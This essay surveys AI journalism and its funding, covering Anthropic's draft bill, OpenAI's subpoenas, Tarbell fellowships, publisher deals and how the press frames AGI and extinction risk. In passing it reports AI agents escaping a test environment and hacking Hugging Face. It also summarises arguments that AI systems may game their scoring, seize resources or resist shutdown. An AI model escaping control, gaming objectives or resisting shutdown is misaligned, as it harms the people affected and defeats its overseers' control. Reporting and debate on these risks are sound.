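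Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would check the labs' models, and the labs could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these terms and the criticism of them.

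The critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found Anthropic's version weaker because evaluators could certify themselves and because blocking a model would be hard. The court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Both bills would override many state AI safety laws, but Anthropic's would also stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Hashim did find that Anthropic's draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, such as its provisions on company security and on AI systems that do AI research.

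Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's published proposals as a bill. He said the draft left out some of what Anthropic eventually wants, conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, was unpersuaded. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he agrees that a circulated draft doesn't include everything a company wants but argues that it shows which compromises the company would accept. That seems right, and the leak was news because outsiders could now compare Anthropic's long-standing public arguments for tough rules with what it was asking for in private.

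### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

Calvin had already been in a dispute with OpenAI. In October 2025 he wrote on X that the company had served him with two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Jason Kwon played down the subpoenas as routine fact-finding in the company's legal battle with Elon Musk.

NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) then showed that subpoenas had gone to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI, not just to Encode. The nonprofits called the demands overly broad and a form of intimidation. The story dates from October 2025, and one of the nonprofits posted it on its own site on the 15th. Max Tani's Semafor article of 7 December first dates the story to "last month" and then to October, which is correct.

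OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who paid the reporter's salary, not about the facts in the story. The reporter was a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which was paying for the placement. One of Tarbell's funders was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns of AI risks and appeared in the story. NBC quietly added a note disclosing the connection.

NBC should have published that note from the start, since readers could reasonably want to know that a group in the story helped fund the reporter's employer. But the omission didn't make the story wrong. The subpoenas were real, Kwon had discussed them publicly, and other groups that hadn't funded Tarbell had made similar complaints.

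### How Tarbell works and who funds it

Fellows at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism spend the summer on a remote course in AI and journalism, meet in person for a week, and then work in a newsroom from September to May. They interview with newsrooms before Tarbell places them, and a placement can run for a second year. Hosts have included TIME, CBS News and MIT Technology Review. Tarbell's *Fellowship* lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows with at least seven years' experience.

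Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants, records $25,993,457 in gifts to the center since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave 89% of it; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave 8%; and the Future of Life Institute gave $150,000, less than 1%.

OpenAI therefore singled out a rather small donor. Tallinn has given about 14 times as much and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. He and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. For a reader concerned about conflicts of interest in a story about OpenAI, those investments are more relevant than the $150,000.

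The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* makes the fullest case against the fellowship. It reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. The fellows also wrote about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, and data centres' energy use. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs, so it gained an AI reporter through outside money while the newsroom's own budget was shrinking.

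The review didn't compare the fellows with other reporters on the beat, which is a serious weakness. Reporters with no connection to Tarbell write about deepfakes and data centres all the time. Some fellows also wrote favourable stories, as the Examiner acknowledged. The Examiner's point about budgets is better, because a donor who pays for more reporters on a subject gets more coverage of it, even if the donor never sees a draft.

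Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, says there is a "strict firewall" between funding and fellows' work. "Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments, or angles," he told Semafor, and he accused OpenAI of trying to discredit reporting whose findings it hadn't addressed. People at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media also told Semafor that the fellows answer to the newsroom's own editors. Coefficient Giving denied any part in coverage decisions through its communications director, Naina Bajekal, a former executive editor of TIME, which regularly hosts fellows.

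Some of the praise for the fellows comes from donors. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several fellows have interviewed, recommended a $10,000 donation on Manifund and wrote that the fellows read the papers and made fewer factual errors than most journalists he deals with. Mowshowitz also reviewed Tarbell favourably there, but he doubted that AI journalism needed much more investment, because he never runs short of material.

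Tani took a position between the two camps. He credited the fellows with legitimate scoops, including some critical of Anthropic, and thought OpenAI deserved strong scrutiny. But with trust in the media at a record low, he wrote that editors "may want to think twice" before taking in journalists paid by a group with a viewpoint. Semafor itself had briefly hosted a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. An expert on nonprofit media ethics declined to give Tani a view because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

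Tarbell has since expanded from paying individual reporters to funding whole teams. In October 2026 it promised to give newsrooms and media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Tani (2026) first reported the plan. The first grants were $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, Roose and Newton's new show, and $250,000 for NPR's Power and Influence team. Editor & Publisher's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* describes the NPR grant as support for coverage of how AI intersects with politics, money and power.

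*Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) reports that recipients keep control of all editorial decisions, but Tarbell has published a list of priorities. The list includes accountability reporting on frontier labs, investigations of lobbying, AI policy, developments in China and AI's "transformative potential". Lobbying investigations would be a good test of grantees' editorial independence, because a grantee that took the subject seriously would sooner or later have to examine Coefficient Giving, as Politico did.

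### Money from the AI companies

AI companies also pay news organisations, often far more. Most of this money comes through content deals, which allow an AI company's chatbot to quote or link to a publisher's articles. Some deals also permit training on the articles. The table lists deals announced between 2023 and 2025 by publishers of much of the leading AI coverage.

| Publisher | Outlets it owned at the time | AI company | Announced |
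|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Springer | Politico, Business Insider | OpenAI | December 2023 |
| Financial Times | Financial Times | OpenAI | April 2024 |
| News Corp | Wall Street Journal | OpenAI | May 2024 |
| The Atlantic | The Atlantic | OpenAI | May 2024 |
| Vox Media | Vox, The Verge | OpenAI | May 2024 |
| TIME | TIME | OpenAI | June 2024 |
| Condé Nast | Wired, The New Yorker | OpenAI | August 2024 |
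| Washington Post | Washington Post | OpenAI | April 2025 |
| New York Times | New York Times | Amazon | May 2025 |

The Journal reported that its parent company's deal with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years, roughly ten times what Tarbell has raised in total. TIME and Vox Media have both hosted Tarbell fellows and signed deals with OpenAI, so a reader who distrusts outside money would have to suspect them of bias both for and against AI companies.

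Vox's coverage is especially hard to predict from its funding. Piper wrote for Future Perfect, a Vox section inspired by effective altruism and partly funded by philanthropic grants. Vox Media announced its OpenAI deal on 29 May 2024, a week after her second story on the exit agreements. The deal did not change the quality of her documents. The Journal published its damaging account of Altman's firing while its owner had a contract with OpenAI. These cases show that a deal doesn't prevent tough reporting, though outsiders can't count the stories that editors decided not to pursue.

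Labs also give grants, mainly to help newsrooms use AI. In October 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft offered up to $10 million, half of it in software credits, through the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, a Philadelphia nonprofit that supports local news. The first five recipients were to hire specialists to build AI tools for tasks such as searching archives and selling advertising. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's site also lists one of the recipients, The Seattle Times, as a partner newsroom.

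The Lenfest money doesn't pay anyone to write about OpenAI, so it is less of a threat to any particular story than a salary for an AI reporter. The risk is that papers become dependent on the company. A local paper that uses a company's software and credits to run its archive has a practical reason to stay on good terms with it. Tarbell's grants don't affect a newsroom's technology, but they add to its coverage of a subject the donors care about. Disclosure helps with both, but it is easier to write a note under an article about OpenAI than to explain how a paper's advertising department works.

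The New York Times has a different kind of conflict of interest. In December 2023 it sued OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of using millions of its articles without permission to train AI models. OpenAI called the suit meritless and argued that such training is fair use, which copyright law allows. Times reporters have therefore covered OpenAI while their employer was seeking damages from it, and the paper has routinely mentioned the lawsuit in their stories. The Times later gained a financial tie to OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, through a deal with Amazon, a major Anthropic investor.

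## How journalists present the risks of AI, and what critics say

People who object to outside funding of AI journalism mostly fear that it will affect framing, meaning which aspects of a subject a story puts first and whose account it follows. Journalists who cover AI frame it very differently, even at the same newspaper. They disagree about how much to believe the labs' predictions and whether the risk of human extinction or the companies' present conduct is the bigger story.

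### Two answers in one newspaper

In a March New York Times column, *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready*, Roose (2025) wrote that AI systems had started to surpass people in math, coding and medical diagnosis. He predicted that at least one company would claim to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI) "probably in 2026 or 2027". He expected people to argue over whether the system was "real" AGI, but thought the argument mostly wouldn't matter, because people would be losing their monopoly on human-level intelligence either way.

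Roose cited better test results and start-ups that let AI write nearly all their code. He also relied on what executives and researchers predicted. He conceded that executives profit from talking up their products, but said independent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio expected much the same. He wanted the country to strengthen its power grid and cyber defences and to write rules against the worst harms. He thought these steps were sensible with or without AGI.

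Two months later his colleague Cade Metz argued nearly the opposite. Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* quotes much of his article. Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere, told the Times that current technology "is not sufficient to get there", because it only predicts the next word or pixel. More than three-quarters of people surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society, thought today's methods were unlikely to produce AGI. Metz argued that forecasts of imminent AGI extrapolate from benchmark tests, which measure only a small part of what people can do.

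The survey is weaker evidence against Roose than it looks. It asked about methods, so a respondent who doubted them could still expect somebody to find a better one soon, or expect systems short of AGI to do great harm. Both writers agree that identifying AGI is largely a matter of opinion. They differ mainly in that Roose gives more weight to the people building the systems, while Metz gives more to academics and sceptics outside the largest labs.

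Metz's claim that machines typically repeat or enhance what they have seen has not held up well. InoSMI's *Open AI приблизила революцию в ИИ* (2026), a Russian translation of a TIME cover story, reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was demonstrating 16 AI systems that split up a hard mathematical problem and assembled a proof. Roose's prediction has a year left to run. In the same story, OpenAI claimed to be 80% of the way to AGI, a figure that is hard to check because AGI has no agreed definition.

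The paper's opinion writers disagreed just as widely in 2025. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) questioned Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, about his forecast that AI could dominate the world from 2027. In *If you're not worried about AI, time to take another look*, Dowd (2025) wrote that "an Armageddon is coming". In *We're already living in the post-A.I. future*, Wallace-Wells (2025) thought AI might change the world but probably wouldn't remake it. He contrasted the calmer mood of August 2025 with 2023, when a survey found that a third to a half of top AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something as bad.

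Ezra Klein's coverage has been closer to Roose's. He opened a March 2025 podcast by saying that people from AI labs and the government kept telling him AGI was about to arrive. His guest was Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to President Biden, and Klein pressed him on how little the government had done about the jobs AGI might destroy. In October he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

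Klein later interviewed Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, for the Ezra Klein Show episode *How Fast Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?* By then, StationLM records, Klein was describing a move "from systems that talk to you to systems that act for you". According to a study guide to the episode, they discussed the loss of entry-level jobs, the lack of a public agenda for AI, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Klein tends to accept the labs' timelines provisionally and ask what governments should do about them. This produces better policy questions than another argument over definitions would, but it leaves the timelines mostly untested.

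### Extinction or corporate power

In December 2018, Vox's Future Perfect section published Kelsey Piper's *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, an early argument for a general audience that AI could pose an existential risk. Piper explained that a system told to maximise some goal may reach it in ways its designers never intended. Her examples included programs that won games by exploiting flaws in the scoring. She argued that a far more capable system with a badly specified goal might acquire resources or resist being switched off, because either would help it succeed. At the time, this argument extrapolated from small examples to very large ones, and Piper acknowledged that experts disagreed about the timing.

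Shakeel Hashim's newsletter, Transformer, starts from similar concerns but covers them mainly as a problem of government. *Government control of AI has begun* led with a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had asked Anthropic not to widen access to its Mythos model, apparently because of its hacking abilities. A later issue, *A secret AI framework won't work*, quoted an OpenAI employee known as roon, who compared AI agents that escape control to "potentially self-replicating life-like forms". Hashim's sympathies are public, since he once ran communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, but he has still criticised Anthropic, including by attacking its draft bill.

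TIME went further than either in March 2023, when it published an essay by Yudkowsky. The Future of Life Institute had just organised an open letter asking labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, enforced by air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary, and he expected that otherwise "literally everyone on Earth will die".

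The next day a Fox News reporter read that prediction aloud at a White House briefing, and people in the room laughed. By the end of May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement calling the risk of extinction a global priority. TIME put "The End of Humanity" on a cover in June and included Yudkowsky in its first list of influential people in AI that September. Nobody knows how much the essay contributed to these events. The editors were right that the argument was newsworthy, but they published it as an opinion piece, without a reporter's questions or an opponent's reply.

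They made a similar choice this October. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that "we all die" from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Geoffrey Irving has worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute, so he is much harder to dismiss as an outsider than Yudkowsky was. But his percentage is still a personal judgement rather than a measurement.

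Other writers focus on the companies themselves. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, follows Sam Altman and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis in *Supremacy* (2024). Both men set out to keep powerful AI from serving only profit. DeepMind spent years seeking more independence from Google and failed, while OpenAI came to depend on Microsoft. Olson concludes that two very large companies took control of the technology, and she thinks talk of extinction drew attention away from harms such as biased systems.

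In *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao compares AI labs to colonial empires. She says they take data and natural resources, rely on cheap labour in poorer countries, and justify this as progress for humanity. Hao has covered AI since 2018, and for the book she spoke to OpenAI's leaders and scientists and to low-level workers around the world, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. Her best evidence is her reporting on labour and on OpenAI's internal conflicts.

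Hao's worst evidence was her claim that a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's roughly 88,000 residents. In November 2025 Andy Masley, a blogger who has run an effective altruism group in Washington, calculated that the ratio was about 0.22, which made her figure about 4,500 times too high.

Google's plan allowed for up to 169 litres of water a second, or about 5.3 billion litres a year. Shared among 88,000 people, that is about 166 litres each a day, an ordinary amount for home use. The centre would therefore have used roughly as much water as the residents did, even at its maximum. Masley got a lower ratio by assuming that it would usually run well below the maximum. Hao acknowledged the error and said she would correct it. She traced it to a confusion between litres and cubic metres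 in figures she had obtained from the Chilean authorities.

The mistake weakens Hao's case on natural resources, which relied heavily on a striking ratio. Residents could still reasonably object to a centre that might double local demand in a drought, but that is a more ordinary planning dispute. The mistake doesn't affect what Hao's sources told her about OpenAI.

Roose's *The AGI Chronicles* (2026) covers much of the same history from the executives' side. According to NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026), the book shows that they have fought over the danger of rogue AI for a decade or more. The excerpt in The Atlantic covered the feud between Altman and Dario Amodei and why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. The feud matters because it led to the founding of OpenAI's closest rival. But a writer who relies on insiders will mostly hear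 what insiders think is important. A data labeller in Nairobi, for example, would probably begin the story elsewhere.

### What researchers have measured

Olson's complaint that extinction talk distracts from present harms is partly a factual claim, which the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have tested. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, and then rated their concerns.

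In experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. In every group, people worried more about immediate harms than about extinction. This is good evidence against the claim that worrying about one AI risk makes ordinary readers worry less about others. It provides little evidence about editors or legislators, who have limited time, and the experiments measured reactions to a few headlines rather than to years of coverage.

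Extinction also took up less of the news than critics tend to suggest. Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos sorted the harms described in news from 27 countries into six categories for *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). Societal risks got the most coverage, followed by legal and rights-related ones. Existential risks ranked fifth, ahead only of environmental ones. The order varied with an outlet's politics.

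In *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), Lu Xian and colleagues used software to classify 24,827 articles published between January 2018 and November 2023, and found that the coverage was mainly neutral to positive. Business stories were the most favourable, while stories about regulation and security ranged from neutral to negative. The result is evidence against the charge that the press is constantly alarmist, but it doesn't rule out hype, because software of this kind can't tell whether a positive article is accurate.

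*An Industry-Led Debate*, an older study by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of the Reuters Institute in Oxford, helps explain the optimism. It examined 760 articles published by six British outlets in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. All three samples of coverage predate the hacking incidents of 2026, so they can't show whether coverage has since become more alarmed.

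### Company claims and company access

In *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* (2022), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan described how industry claims turn into news. They read more than 50 articles from five outlets, including the Times and CNN. The faults they listed include treating company spokespeople as neutral experts, repeating marketing terms, illustrating stories about software with humanoid robots, and discussing a tool's limits only in a paragraph about what "skeptics" say. The list is a practical guide for editors, but it doesn't show how common each fault is.

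In April 2023, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported from inside Google that one of the company's AI programs had learned to translate Bengali after a little prompting, although nobody had trained it in the language. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, pointed to the company's own research paper, which listed Bengali in the model's training data. The programme had presented a fairly ordinary result as a mystery, and a call to one outside expert would probably have prevented the mistake.

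Reporters can fairly reply that a self-interested claim may still be true. Roose looked for people who agreed with the labs and had less to gain. That works for a forecast, which nobody can verify yet, but it isn't enough for a claim like the one about Bengali, which a reporter could have checked that week.

Access creates a further problem, because a company can withdraw it. Hao spent three days at OpenAI in 2019 for a profile in MIT Technology Review. After she described a gap between the company's public ideals and its secrecy, OpenAI refused to talk to her for three years, which other reporters presumably noticed. Publishers and news outlets also advertise their access. The publisher of *The AGI Chronicles* promises "unprecedented access" to the labs, according to Adlibris' *AGI Chronicles* (2026), and TIME's editors used the same phrase for their August cover story on OpenAI.

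Alex Heath's cover story, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), is a fair test of how much access softens a reporter's coverage. Heath got more than two hours with Altman and saw demonstrations of OpenAI's new model, Astra. He asked about failure as well as plans, and Altman told him, "We clearly had some missteps as a company" (quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*, 2026). Heath also reported annualised revenue of about $40 billion for OpenAI and more than $65 billion for Anthropic, which had overtaken it.

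Heath also included details unflattering to OpenAI. InoSMI's translation opens with protesters outside the office and a tall hedge that hid them from the lobby. It covers the departure of senior safety staff and at least ten lawsuits in California alleging that ChatGPT had worsened delusions or suicidal thoughts, in some cases before a user's death. He disclosed that TIME has a licensing deal with OpenAI and that Salesforce, run by TIME's owner Marc Benioff, has invested in Anthropic.

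So access did not make Heath uncritical, but it did limit his evidence. A company picks the tasks for its own demonstrations, and they can't show how often a model fails. Altman also chose what to tell him about his mistakes. For their April investigation, the New Yorker's reporters had hundreds of pages of internal documents, including more than 200 pages of Amodei's notes, according to Tech Brew. They could compare what OpenAI's leaders told the public about safety with what colleagues had written down at the time.

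### The charge of alarmism, and September 2026

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, thinks journalists too readily believe frightening claims about AI. In *The AI Doomers' Playbook* (2023), published on the site Techdirt a few weeks after TIME published a piece by Yudkowsky, she accused mass media of bringing a fringe view into the mainstream. She has also traced how much effective altruist money supports the organisations that issue the warnings. She suspects that predictions of doom make AI companies look good by implying that their products are powerful enough to end the world.

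Her argument about money is fair within limits, but it fits some of this year's events poorly. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. On 9 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His post had 170 million views, according to X. Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed, posted that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces both posts.

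Coxon wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", and giving up a job at Anthropic makes that easier to believe, but a sincere fear can still be wrong. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, called anxiety about AI rational but the days of conversation that followed "absurd and irresponsible". Weiss-Blatt's advice to examine closely the reasoning behind a frightening prediction also applies when the person making it is sincere.

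The episode changed what several commentators wrote. Noah Smith, an economics blogger who had published a post titled *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* in 2023, now wrote that both sceptics and China needed to be "properly scared". In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, Yglesias (2026) admitted that he hadn't thought much of Coxon's resignation at first. He had hosted Piper on a podcast about AI safety in March 2021 and had heard the arguments so often since that he misjudged the news. His mistake suggests that long familiarity with a subject can make a writer worse at judging news about it.

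In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, Thompson (2026) asked why people would build something they think might destroy the world, and whether their fears were justified or reflected misconceptions about AI and China. He had been talking to people in the industry for weeks before Coxon quit. He reported that dozens of politicians called for new rules afterwards.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes for The New Yorker, has changed his mind about policy but hardly at all about the technology. He says in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine. He also dismisses recursive self-improvement as an idea futurists have promoted since the 1960s, but that dismissal is too quick. According to StationLM, Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, says he no longer writes code and uses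 Claude Code to build Claude Code. People still direct that work, but it is a real step towards recursive self-improvement.

Newport is more persuasive about the Hugging Face attack. He compares OpenAI's test to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one wins a navigation contest. He thinks the labs' belief in superintelligence makes them careless, and he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Smith wants action because the researchers may be right about extinction. Newport now wants the government to intervene too, but his reason is that he thinks they are wrong and reckless.
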